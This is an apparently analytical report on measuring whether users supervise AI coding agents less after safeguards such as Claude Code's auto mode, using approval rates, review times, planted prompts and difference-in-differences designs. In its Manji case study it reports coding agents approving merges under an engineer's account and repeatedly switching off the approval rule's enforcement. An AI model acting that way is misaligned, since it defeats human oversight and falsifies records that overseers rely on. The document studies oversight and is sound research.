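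Changes of this size are realistic. On the same 10,000 tool calls, Anthropic's auto mode classifier wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions when it used only its fast first stage, and 0.4 percent when a slower second stage rechecked the flagged actions. Definitions can change too, and Cursor had to redo its evaluation set after revising the categories of behaviour that its reviewer should recognise. A team that has to replace its labelling model should run the new one on the calls from both periods.

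Even an unchanged labelling model can make different errors after a safeguard launches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing old error rates depends on the judge behaving the same way on new material. A model that reads the whole conversation may rate the same command as safer when the conversation shows that a sandbox is on. Removing mentions of the safeguard from the model's input would help, as would checking a fresh sample by hand in each period.

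### Permission grants as a stock of delegated power

Tool calls show only what an agent did, while permission grants show what it could do without asking. These grants build up over time. For example, a user might write a rule in March that allows any Python command but not need it for anything dangerous until July. The tool calls from March wouldn't show the risk that the user accepted that month.

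The number of permission rules is a poor measure of how much an agent may do without asking, because rules differ so much in breadth. In Claude Code, `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run a project's tests, while `Bash(python:*)` lets it run almost any code. Anthropic notes that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, whatever the model has been told, so an analyst could take a fixed list of, say, 100 sample actions and work out how many would run without a permission prompt under each user's settings.

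The same rule is also more dangerous when the agent has access to more data and systems. Anthropic notes that an agent on a corporate laptop inside a company network has different data access and stakes from the same agent on a personal phone. A record of grants should therefore include the agent's credentials, the systems it is connected to, and whether it can change data there or only read it.

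When permissions expire matters because old grants remain after a user's attitude has changed. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, a "don't ask again" choice lasts until the end of the session for file edits but persists within the project for shell commands. If users add a permanent rule every month and never delete one, the total number of rules grows even though their willingness to take risks is constant. The numbers of grants added and deleted each month are better signs of a change in that willingness than the total.

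Anthropic published figures on these settings for June 2026, two months before it began making auto mode the default:

- 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.
- 62 percent had either used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
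- 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

If the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, then nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one. The 62 percent covers anything users had ever done, so it can only rise within a fixed group of people. The 25 percent is a share of sessions, and a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. These figures are a useful baseline, though none of them measures an offset. The share of users with a shell rule was already growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, so continued growth after August wouldn't by itself show that auto mode had made people less cautious.

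Auto mode suspends broad rules without deleting them, so the settings files overstate what an agent can do unchecked in that mode. For those sessions, an analyst should count only narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` as active. Anthropic notes that rules that allow actions have no effect in bypass mode, since almost everything runs anyway. A user with no rules may therefore have delegated the most power.

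An analyst therefore needs to measure both the rules that users have written, which reflect their choices, and the actions that the agent can take without review in its current mode, which reflect exposure. After a switch to auto mode, users may grant fewer new permissions without having become more cautious, because they see fewer prompts where they can click "don't ask again".

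## Measuring how closely users supervise the agent

Users may respond to a safeguard by reading less of what the agent proposes or by no longer watching it work, even if they delegate nothing riskier. Either habit raises *g*, the share of dangerous actions that gets through every check. An analyst has to infer users' attention from which actions they approve, how fast they approve them, when they stop the agent, and whether they look at the result.

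### Auto-approve rate

The auto-approve rate is the share of sessions in which the agent acts without asking the user to approve each action. Computing it requires each session's starting mode and every later mode change. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation page, Claude Code can export an event for each change that records the old mode, the new mode and usually the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut.

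In Anthropic's February 2026 study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. The rise was gradual, which suggests growing trust. But Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been slow to change a setting they never liked.

A new default can change the auto-approve rate much faster. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in it unless someone had chosen another mode. This raises the rate without any decision by the user. Logs should therefore record whether the user, an administrator or the product set the starting mode, and analysts should look for risk compensation among users who chose the mode themselves.

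It is also hard to measure supervision by counting tool calls that ran without a prompt. Claude Code labels each permission decision with its source. According to Anthropic, the label "config" covers calls allowed by a rule, the current mode or an earlier grant, as well as calls to inherently safe tools, but the event doesn't record which of these applied. A session spent mostly reading files would therefore show a high rate of automatic approval even if the user checked every important command.

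### Approval rate per prompt

The approval rate is the number of permission prompts a user approves divided by the number they answer. Claude Code separately labels a one-time yes, a "don't ask again" yes, a no, and a prompt the user dismissed without answering. Anthropic's Cowork, another agent product, logs the same four labels. The calculation should include only these four, because "config" decisions would add thousands of approvals that no user gave. Dismissals need a separate rule because Claude Code treats them as rejections, even though a user may dismiss a prompt just to type a new instruction.

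Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of prompts in Anthropic's March 2026 account and 97 percent in its August account. The fall in rejections, from 7 percent to 3 percent, may have causes other than users taking less care. The people answering prompts had probably changed, because anyone who moved to auto mode stopped answering most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature on 24 March as a preview for team customers, and the company opened it to all users on 10 July. The agent may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands by August. The difference can't serve as a measured trend, because neither account gives the period or the sample behind its figure.

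Even a perfectly measured approval rate can't show whether a user approved requests because they were safe or because the user reviewed them carelessly. In the invented example below, two users each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 9 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97.1% |
| Careless user | 1 of 10 | 28 of 990 | 97.1% |

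The careless user happens to get a few more harmless commands that they don't want, such as one that installs a tool they dislike. They refuse these, and in the approval rate those refusals offset the eight extra dangerous commands they let through. When dangerous commands are this rare, the approval rate mostly measures how often the agent proposes something the user doesn't want.

### Plan rejections

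Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of these plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. So although users as a group approve nearly every command, they don't approve everything they are shown.

The contrast is weaker evidence of careless prompt review than it looks. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different design, because a plan contains many choices, whereas a permission prompt covers one command, usually a routine one. Nobody knows what share of prompts a fully attentive user would refuse, but there is no reason to expect it to be near 39 percent.

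With a record of each plan and the user's answer, an analyst can compute the share of plans that users reject. That share should fall if a safeguard makes people less careful, but better plans and clearer requests would also lower it. It may rise after a launch if users who no longer approve each step put more effort into the plan, which would mean they have moved their supervision earlier. Recording the changes users ask for would help distinguish concern about risk ("don't touch the live database") from other preferences ("use a different chart library").

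### Review time

Claude Code can record how long each tool call waited for a permission decision, along with the decision and its source. Very short waits before approval suggest little supervision, since a user can hardly read a request carefully in half a second, but long waits are much harder to interpret.

Recorded review time starts when the approval prompt appears, even if no one is at the keyboard. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a request for approval can stay pending indefinitely. A user who returns after an hour away and approves at once has a recorded review time of an hour. Someone running six agents may leave a prompt waiting while they deal with the other five. If a safeguard encourages people to run more agents in parallel, recorded review times could rise even as each prompt gets less attention.

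A few long waits can dominate an average. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, took the duration of tool calls by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and subtracted the time the tool ran. The leftover time averaged 1.38 seconds, but the median was only 0.16 seconds and the longest 1 percent were at least 10.2 seconds. Most of those calls can't have waited for a person. TraceLab treats the leftover time as an upper bound on waiting because it also includes delays in starting commands.

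Medians are therefore safer than averages, once the analyst has removed calls that needed no human decision. The analyst might also use cut-offs, reporting the share of prompts answered in under a second and grouping waits of more than five minutes separately. The long waits should stay in the data because some belong to careful users who opened a file to check what a command would do. The analyst should choose the cut-offs before seeing the results and use the same ones for the periods before and after the launch.

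Supervision measured as a share of time can fall just because the agent works for longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study based on Claude Code telemetry, defines supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a human is active, where a turn is one stretch of agent work between human inputs. Supervision was low (30 percent or less) in 83 percent of the very longest turns, against 9 percent of turns outside the longest tenth. Much of that gap could come from turn length alone, since five minutes of attention is half of a ten-minute turn but only 8 percent of an hour-long one.

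Claude Code's activity counter also measures users' time mainly by their keyboard use, and careful readers may not type much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study with hidden defects in an agent's code, participants went without typing for 62 percent of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43 percent where they didn't. They also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed it, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defects, so not all of it is evidence of closer reading.

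### When the mix of prompts changes

A sandbox changes the mix of prompts a user sees, and medians and cut-offs can't correct for that. Suppose a user gets 100 routine prompts and 5 risky ones each week, and a new sandbox makes the routine prompts unnecessary, leaving only the 5 risky ones.

| | Before the sandbox | After the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 100, at 2 seconds each | None |
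| Risky prompts | 5, at 10 seconds each | 5, at 6 seconds each |
| Average review time | 2.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Median review time | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |

The user now spends 40 percent less time on each risky prompt, yet both the average and the median rise, which makes the user appear more careful. The approval rate can mislead in the same way. If this user always approved the routine prompts and always refused one of the five risky ones, their approval rate would fall from 99 percent to 80 percent even though their judgments had not changed.

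The remedy is again to compare actions of the same kind, such as pushes to shared code. The comparison can include only kinds of action that still produce prompts in both periods, so it cannot measure how closely users reviewed the 100 routine prompts that disappeared.

Claude Code's optional traces can label a shell command by its first program, such as `git`, without exporting the full text. That label is too broad for this purpose. An analyst needs either the full command or labels, assigned before the text was removed, for how reversible the command is and how far its effects reach.

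Even within one kind of action, the remaining prompts may be unusual. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, so the classifier had probably flagged any push that reaches the user this way as dangerous. Longer review of those pushes wouldn't show that users had become more careful in general.

### Interruptions

Some users supervise by watching the agent and stopping it when something looks wrong. The usual measure of this is the share of turns they interrupt. In Anthropic's February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent, even though they also auto-approved more. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but Anthropic adds that experienced users may also be attempting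 harder tasks.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by reason, 32 percent were users supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7 percent came from users who already had enough help to continue alone. Counting only corrections would give a better measure of supervision, but that requires reliably labeling why each user interrupted. Jellyfish Research couldn't distinguish an interruption from a user adding more information.

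Interruptions should become less frequent if users feel safer and stop watching, but also if the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Switching to auto mode should increase interruptions even among users who are exactly as careful as before. In manual mode, they can stop an unwanted command by refusing a prompt, but in auto mode they may have to interrupt the agent. A flat interruption rate after the switch could therefore mean that users have become less careful. Longer turns also give users more opportunities to interrupt, so interruptions per hour of agent work are easier to compare than interruptions per turn.

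### Inspection of changes

Users can also check the work once it is finished. For a coding agent, an analyst could calculate the share of changed files that the user opened before accepting them, or the share of tasks in which the user ran a test after the agent's last edit. Both can fall for harmless reasons. A user may read the changes in another program that sends no telemetry, or a team's automatic tests may make a manual run unnecessary.

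Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of 71 tasks with a hidden defect. In 23 of those 65, they only ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example. They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 28. A log that recorded only "user ran a test" would not distinguish a rerun of the supplied example from a well-targeted new test.

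The content of the test is more informative. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, while testing a cancelled charge would not. An analyst who knows what later went wrong can assess whether the user's checks could have caught it, but this manual work is realistic only for a sample.

### Approvals that agents submit

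All these measures are reliable only if the person named in the log made the decision, but the log sometimes records one click as many decisions. According to Anthropic, when developers build Claude Code into other software through its Agent SDK, later calls that match a saved rule carry the same "user" label as the original choice, whereas in ordinary interactive sessions they are labeled "config". Mixing the two kinds of session would inflate the approval rate.

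An agent can also give the approval itself. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of software changes at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required someone other than a change's author to approve it before it was merged into the main branch, the shared version of the code. From 3 to 16 October, all 263 merges into that branch, excluding routine updates by a bot, met the rule. But for 71 of them (27 percent), the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

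In 57 of those 71 merges, the code also showed signs that the engineer had used an agent to help write it. A different agent had submitted the approval, although the record showed one person reviewing another's work.

Manji had made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and asked an agent to pass them on, and had left others to the agents, but kept no record of which was which. The figure therefore doesn't show how many changes went in without a human decision. This is a serious gap for a study of risk compensation, because a manager who starts leaving approvals to an agent is supervising less, yet the share of changes with an approval stays at 100 percent.

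Manji argues that a log needs more than an account name to show that a person made a decision. Agents should have their own identities, and only people should hold the credentials for approvals that count. For each approval, the log should record the session that submitted it, the person whose decision the session carried out, the exact version approved, and the time. The confirmation must come through a channel that the agent can't use, since the agent could otherwise write "approved by the lead" itself. The log should also record changes to the approval rule. In late September and early October, agents at Bashi AI repeatedly switched off enforcement to merge individual changes.

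A person's decision still doesn't prove that they read the code closely. One of Manji's two engineers used review agents to read the code and draft comments, then checked their findings and decided what to post. Quick approvals can also be reasonable. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI because the code had changed after the review, and in 29 of those cases the changes only brought the branch up to date with the main branch. The same engineer described re-approving unchanged work as "close to zero effort". Analysts should separate these repeat approvals from first reviews before treating a fall in review time as a loss of care.

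### Planted test prompts

A more direct way to measure attention is to plant a dangerous request that can't run, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. A company could do the same with a random sample of real users before and after it adds a safeguard. The analyst writes the requests, so their mix stays the same. The share refused also estimates how often users stop something dangerous, which an approval rate can't do.

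One prompt per user gives little information about that user, so the method needs large groups. A study would need about 700 users in each period to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 15 to 10 percent. The tests should also come at the same point in each session, because Anthropic's testers became less attentive as they saw more prompts. A sandbox that removes most prompts might raise the refusal rate just by making users less tired.

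Planted prompts can damage trust. A user who refuses one may spend an hour looking for the cause, or report an attack to their security team. Once the company admits the request was a test, users have reason to suspect that the next real warning is also a test. An employer can get consent by announcing that tests will happen, as many do with fake phishing emails, but people who expect a test are likely to read more carefully than usual.

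*Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence that testing people makes them check more carefully. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and one concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Participants fixed 28 percent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, although practice may explain part of the increase. The extra vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is very uncertain. Testing each person once and explaining the test only after the study ends would limit the effect of testing on behavior.

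A less intrusive option that requires no deception is to run an action classifier silently in Manual mode and count how often users approve the actions it flags. But when dangerous actions are rare, many flags will be false alarms, which users can approve without being careless.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

The predictions below assume that the analyst compares like actions and that a person gave each approval.

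| Signal | Change that risk compensation predicts | Main innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve rate | Rises | The product's default mode changed |
| Approval rate per prompt | Rises | The agent proposes fewer unwanted actions |
| Share of plans rejected | Falls | The agent writes better plans |
| Median review time for the same kind of action | Falls | Users recognise commands they have read before |
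| Interruptions per hour of agent work | Fall | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| Inspection of finished changes | Falls | Users inspect the work in another program |
| Share of planted prompts refused | Falls | The tests came later in the session, when users were more tired |

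## Staged rollouts and difference-in-differences

Many things other than risk compensation that could change users' behaviour, such as a better agent, would also affect users without the safeguard. Comparing users with and without it can therefore rule out these other causes, and the comparison is most reliable when the safeguard is assigned at random.

### Assigning the safeguard by chance

Companies often release a feature to a few users at a time, in case something goes wrong. A company can turn the staged release of a safeguard into an experiment by randomly choosing which accounts get it in each wave and withholding it from one random group until the study ends. If colleagues influence one another, the company may need to randomize whole teams instead of individual accounts.

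*Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) finds that rolling out a feature to users at a constant rate gives close to the most precise estimate possible of its effect. That result assumes the effect is constant, whereas trust in a safeguard probably builds over weeks. Keeping a held-out group to the end may reduce precision somewhat, but it lets the analyst see how the response develops.

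The analyst should compare users by the group they were assigned to, including those who turn the safeguard off. Suppose that a fifth of the users in each group are cautious, and that 2 percent of the tasks they delegate are irreversible, compared with 6 percent for everyone else. If everyone delegates the same number of tasks and the safeguard doesn't change what they delegate, the average is 5.2 percent in both groups. But if all the cautious users who get the safeguard switch it off and the analyst drops them, the average in that group rises to 6 percent, and the analyst would mistake the difference for risk compensation.

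The study also has to last long enough for habits to settle. In the first week, some users will test the safeguard with staged attacks, and others will watch it closely because it is new. Drivers in Yang and colleagues' study responded more strongly to warning systems with each month of use. A two-week trial of an agent safeguard could easily end before users learn to rely on it.

Users who are held out of a rollout go without the safeguard. This is easier to justify if the company couldn't have released it to everyone at once, or if nobody yet knows whether it reduces harm for people who already check carefully. The company should decide in advance how large a difference in harm between the two groups would end the study early.

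### Separating belief from protection

Users respond only to a safeguard they know about, so a second random assignment can separate the effect of knowing about the safeguard from the protection it provides. The company tells only a randomly chosen subset of the users with the safeguard that they have it. The harm figures below are invented.

| Group | Harmful actions per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
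| No safeguard | 10 |
| Safeguard, not announced | 4 |
| Safeguard, announced | 5 |

Users in the unannounced group have no reason to change their habits, so the fall from 10 to 4 is the reduction the safeguard achieves when behaviour stays the same. This reduction of 6 is the predicted reduction in the formula for the offset fraction, and it is hard to measure any other way. The actual reduction among users who know about the safeguard is 5, so the offset fraction is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17.

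A complete design would have a fourth group of users who are falsely told that they have a safeguard, but the offset fraction can be estimated without this group.

When harms are too rare to count, the analyst can compare the number of requests for irreversible actions in the two groups that have the safeguard. Dividing the announced group's monthly requests per user by the unannounced group's gives an estimate of *k*, the factor by which users multiply dangerous actions.

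This design only works for safeguards that users are unlikely to notice by themselves, such as a checkpoint saved in the background. Users would notice auto mode within minutes because the permission prompts would stop. Even a background safeguard becomes noticeable once it blocks something, so the unannounced group will slowly learn about it, and the difference between the groups will shrink. An announcement could also make people more careful if it says that agents sometimes delete the wrong files, even when its purpose is to tell them that they can now get the files back.

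### Difference-in-differences from four averages

Often the company has already released the safeguard to one group of users without choosing them at random. The two groups may then have differed from the start. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing how much each group changed. It uses four averages, one for each group before and after the launch:

$$\text{DiD} = (\bar{Y}_{\text{with, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{with, before}}) - (\bar{Y}_{\text{without, after}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without, before}})$$

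In this invented example, the outcome is the share of delegated tasks that include an irreversible action.

| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who got the safeguard | 6.0% | 8.4% | +2.4 points |
| Users who did not | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 point |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +1.4 points |

The users with the safeguard delegated riskier work from the beginning, but comparing the changes in each group removes that constant gap. The other group rose by 1 point, perhaps because the agent got better at sending emails. The method assumes that the first group would also have risen by 1 point without the safeguard, to 7.0 percent. It actually reached 8.4 percent, so if the safeguard didn't change the number of tasks, *k* is 8.4/7.0, or 1.2.

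With many users and weeks, analysts usually get the same estimate from a regression:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the irreversible share for user *i* in week *t*. The user effect $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything constant about that person, such as a job that involves a lot of email. The week effect $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever changed for everyone that week, such as a holiday. $D_{it}$ is 1 once the user has the safeguard and 0 before, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining variation. If there is one launch date and the same users appear every week, β equals the result from the four averages. The standard error should allow for the similarity between a user's weeks, because 20 weeks from one person hold much less information than one week from each of 20 people.

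### The parallel-trends assumption

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had got the safeguard, even if their levels differed. Nobody can check this parallel trends assumption directly, because the users who got the safeguard never went through those weeks without it.

The parallel trends assumption also depends on whether the analyst measures change in percentage points or in proportion to the starting level. In the example, the comparison group rose by 1 percentage point, or a fifth. If the other group would also have risen by a fifth, it would have reached 7.2 percent instead of 7.0, and *k* would be 1.17. Cohen and Einav's seat belt results depended on the same choice. According to *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), parallel trends will typically be sensitive to this choice unless release timing is random.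 With random timing, the groups should start at about the same level, so both measures should give nearly the same answer.

Analysts usually use an event-study plot to check whether the two groups' trends were parallel before launch. It shows the gap between the groups in each week, relative to the gap in the last week before launch. If the trends were parallel, the pre-launch points should lie close to zero. The post-launch points show whether the response appeared at once, built up slowly or faded.

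A flat line before launch supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. One group's prices or deadlines, for example, may also have changed in launch week. The data may also be too noisy to reveal a difference in trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) describes simulations by the economist Jonathan Roth, based on papers in three leading economics journals. Many of the trend differences that the usual tests would catch only half the time produced a bias at least as large as the estimated effect. In the simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), a test with a sample of 1,000 missed a steady drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 37 percent of the time.

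Continuing only if the test finds no difference in earlier trends can increase the bias. Suppose that risk was already rising faster among the users who later got the safeguard. The gap between the groups will look flat before launch mainly when, by chance, these users' figure for the last week before launch was unusually low. The analyst measures every later week against that week, so the low figure makes the apparent effect of the safeguard larger. Roth showed in *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) that samples which pass the test can be more biased than the average sample. If the earlier trends really are parallel, continuing only after a pass does no harm.

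*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes alternative tests, which an analyst can pass only with positive evidence that the difference in trends before treatment was negligible. Unlike with the usual tests, noisy data make these harder to pass. Applied to data from a 2004 study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, the new test cast doubt on the reported effects, which might come from trend differences that the usual tests couldn't detect.

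Another approach, which Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed, is to calculate how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result. Suppose the estimated effect four weeks after launch is 1.4 points, and the gap between the groups never changed by more than 0.2 points in a week before launch. If the gap could drift by that much each week after launch, the total drift could reach 0.8 points, and the true effect would lie between 0.6 and 2.2 points, ignoring sampling error. On the same basis, the true effect could be zero only if the weekly drift reached 0.35 points, which is 1.75 times the largest change seen before launch. Readers can then judge whether drift of that size is plausible, which is more useful than knowing only that a test was passed.

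### When groups start at different times

Many safeguards roll out in waves. The regression above can then give badly wrong estimates if people's response to the safeguard grows over time, because it compares people who are just getting the safeguard with people who already have it.

The invented figures below show the irreversible share in three cohorts of equal size. Without the safeguard, the share would be 5 percent in every cohort and month. With it, the share rises by 1 percentage point for each month of use.

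| Cohort | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (starts in month 2) | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Late (starts in month 4) | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Held out | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The safeguard's true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points for the early cohort and 1 point for the late cohort, which average 1.75. The regression gives 1.1, because it weights the four effects unequally:

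$$\beta = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.1$$

The regression gives the largest effect a negative weight. In month 4, it partly compares the late cohort's rise with that of the early cohort, whose share is rising by just as much. That comparison alone would suggest that the safeguard had no effect on the late cohort. The econometrician Andrew Goodman-Bacon and others described this problem around 2020. Hull (2026) explains in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* that the regression can even produce a negative estimate when every true effect is positive.

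*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), by Callaway and Sant'Anna, avoids the problem by making only clean comparisons. For the cohort that starts in month *c*, the effect in month *t* is

$$\text{effect}(c,t) = (\bar{Y}_{c,t} - \bar{Y}_{c,c-1}) - (\bar{Y}_{0,t} - \bar{Y}_{0,c-1})$$

where the subscript 0 marks users who still don't have the safeguard in month *t*. In the example, the steps are:

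1. For the early cohort in months 2 and 3, compare its rise since month 1 with the late and held-out cohorts. Neither has changed, so the effects are 1 and 2 points.
2. For the early cohort in month 4, use only the held-out cohort, because the late cohort now has the safeguard. The effect is 3 points.
3. For the late cohort in month 4, compare its rise since month 3 with the held-out cohort. The effect is 1 point.
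4. Average the four effects, which gives 1.75 points.

The analyst can also average by time since launch, which gives 1 point in the first month of use, 2 in the second and 3 in the third. A response that grows as users come to trust the safeguard would produce this pattern. But the second- and third-month figures come only from the early cohort, whose users may differ from later ones.

Without the held-out cohort, the ordinary regression would give an estimate of just 0.5 points. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would have nobody left to compare with in month 4, so it would estimate only the effects in months 2 and 3. Having no estimate for month 4 is better than having a wrong one, but losing that month is a good reason to keep some users held out.

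*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, proposes another method, imputation. The analyst estimates the user and week effects only from observations without the safeguard, then uses them to predict what each user would have done without it. The safeguard's estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted outcomes.

Hull used AI agents to rerun 1,430 published analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching from the ordinary regression to clean comparisons reversed the estimate's sign in 14.9 percent of cases, and switching to imputation did so in 12.0 percent. Many of these reversals were noise around small effects. Reversals in which the two estimates differed by a statistically significant amount made up only 3.9 and 2.8 percent of all cases, respectively.

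The problem may be worse for product data. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same tests to papers from two business journals, where the events studied include feature launches. Estimates changed sign in 25.1 percent of cases with clean comparisons and 18.0 percent with imputation. Disagreements were concentrated in data where people or firms come and go, and in studies where everyone eventually got the treatment. Both conditions are common with agent products. Each percentage comes from fewer than 30 papers, so a few unusual studies could have moved it a lot.

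Newer methods are also less precise. In Proserpio's sample, their standard errors were on average 1.61 and 1.30 times as large as those from the ordinary regression, which makes a small response harder to detect. The ordinary regression is fine when there is a single launch date, so there is no reason to accept the extra noise.

### A staggered study of coding agents

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used a staggered design to study open-source projects that began using coding agents. They searched pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from January 2024 to November 2025 and dated each project's adoption to the month of its first pull request by an agent. Their methods largely follow *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of projects that adopted Cursor.

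Projects chose whether and when to adopt, so Agarwal and colleagues needed similar projects for comparison. They matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had seemed about as likely to adopt, based on their activity over the previous months. The 401 adopters with no sign of earlier AI coding tools had 606 comparison projects, and the 117 that had already used AI code editors had 73. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effects by imputation.

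| Average change after adoption | No earlier AI tools | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Lines of code added | +76.6% | −6.3% |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +17.7% | +19.0% |
| Code complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

In projects that had already used an AI editor, neither the effects on output nor the rise in warnings was statistically significant. The averages also combine effects that changed greatly over time. In projects with no earlier AI tools, lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption, then stayed roughly 50 to 110 percent above the predicted level. A simple comparison of the month before and the month after would have greatly overstated the lasting effect.

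In an event-study plot, two months before their first agent pull request, projects that had already used an AI editor showed significantly higher complexity than predicted. The agent can't have caused that, unless people were using one earlier without leaving a trace. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences isolated but concerning. Some of the 42.9 percent may therefore reflect an existing trend in those projects.

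The study also left out adopters with fewer than ten agent pull requests, which excludes projects that tried an agent and soon gave up. Its figures therefore probably overstate the average effect across all projects that tried an agent. Dropping users who switch off a safeguard is the same error.

None of these outcomes measures how careful people were. Warnings could increase because maintainers reviewed agents' code less closely, or because agents wrote more complicated code and maintainers reviewed it as carefully as before. To study risk compensation, an analyst could keep the design but set each project's treatment date to when it added a safeguard, such as an automatic security check. The outcome could be the share of agents' pull requests that the project accepted without any comment from a person.

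### Claude Code's change of default

Researchers could apply these methods to the release of auto mode, a safeguard in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the starting mode for some customers weeks before others, and the product's changelog records most of the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Anthropic announced the new default and stopped charging for the classifier | Individual and Team plans |
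| 14 August | New sessions started in auto mode | Individual and Team plans |
| 19 September | Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier | Enterprise, API and cloud customers |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions started in auto mode | Customers using other companies' clouds, and anyone with telemetry off |
| 28 September | Interactive sessions started in auto mode | Every remaining plan and provider, including Enterprise |

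Team and Enterprise customers are a natural comparison, since both are organisations. The period after launch would run for five weeks, from 14 August to 18 September, which may be too short for habits to settle. It would end then because the price change on 19 September affected only the comparison group. On 22 September, Anthropic also changed the default model on the individual Pro plan and the standard Team plan, but not on Enterprise.

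The pre-launch period should end on 6 August, the day before the announcement. It can't start much before mid-July if both groups are to have similar access to auto mode, because Anthropic opened auto mode to all users on 10 July and cloud customers needed a special setting until about then. That leaves less than four weeks of pre-launch data, so an event-study plot could easily miss a difference in trends between the groups.

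The analyst could use the share of requests that would lead to an irreversible action as the outcome, rather than counts of prompts or manual approvals, because auto mode itself removes most of those. Claude Code began attaching the plan and provider to customer-exported logs only on 3 November, so the analyst would also need to match earlier logs to billing records.

Team and Enterprise customers differ in ways that could break the parallel-trends assumption. A large company may freeze risky changes over the summer and resume them in September, while a start-up works straight through. Adding individual users would make this worse, because many may be students whose work changes when term begins. An analyst could address this by comparing organisations of similar size in the same industry, or by checking whether their requests diverged in August and September of 2025.

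Many people's starting mode did not change on 14 August, because any mode that a user or administrator had set overrode the new default, and some users had already switched to auto mode by choice. The comparison group also changed. Enterprise administrators could turn auto mode on for everyone, and during those five weeks Claude Code added a "switch to auto mode" option to some permission prompts, including ones shown to Enterprise users. These factors make the two groups more alike, so the comparison would understate the effect on the people whose mode changed. Suppose the new default moved half of Team users and nobody in the comparison group. If it affected nobody else, an average effect of 0.5 points across Team users would mean an average of 1 point among the users it moved. The same reasoning can help correct for users choosing their own mode.

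The change could mean opposite things for the users it did move, depending on their previous mode. Users coming from Manual mode replaced their own review with the classifier's. Those who had set bypass mode as their default kept it, but Anthropic asked them once whether they wanted to switch, and any who agreed gained a check they hadn't had. The average across both groups could be close to zero even if each had responded strongly, so analysts should separate users by the mode they mostly used in July.

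Enterprise users, the comparison group, could also read the announcement, which included the favourable results of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. If it made them trust auto mode more, some of the response would appear in their data. Some Team users probably switched during the week of notice, so that week belongs in neither the before period nor the after period.

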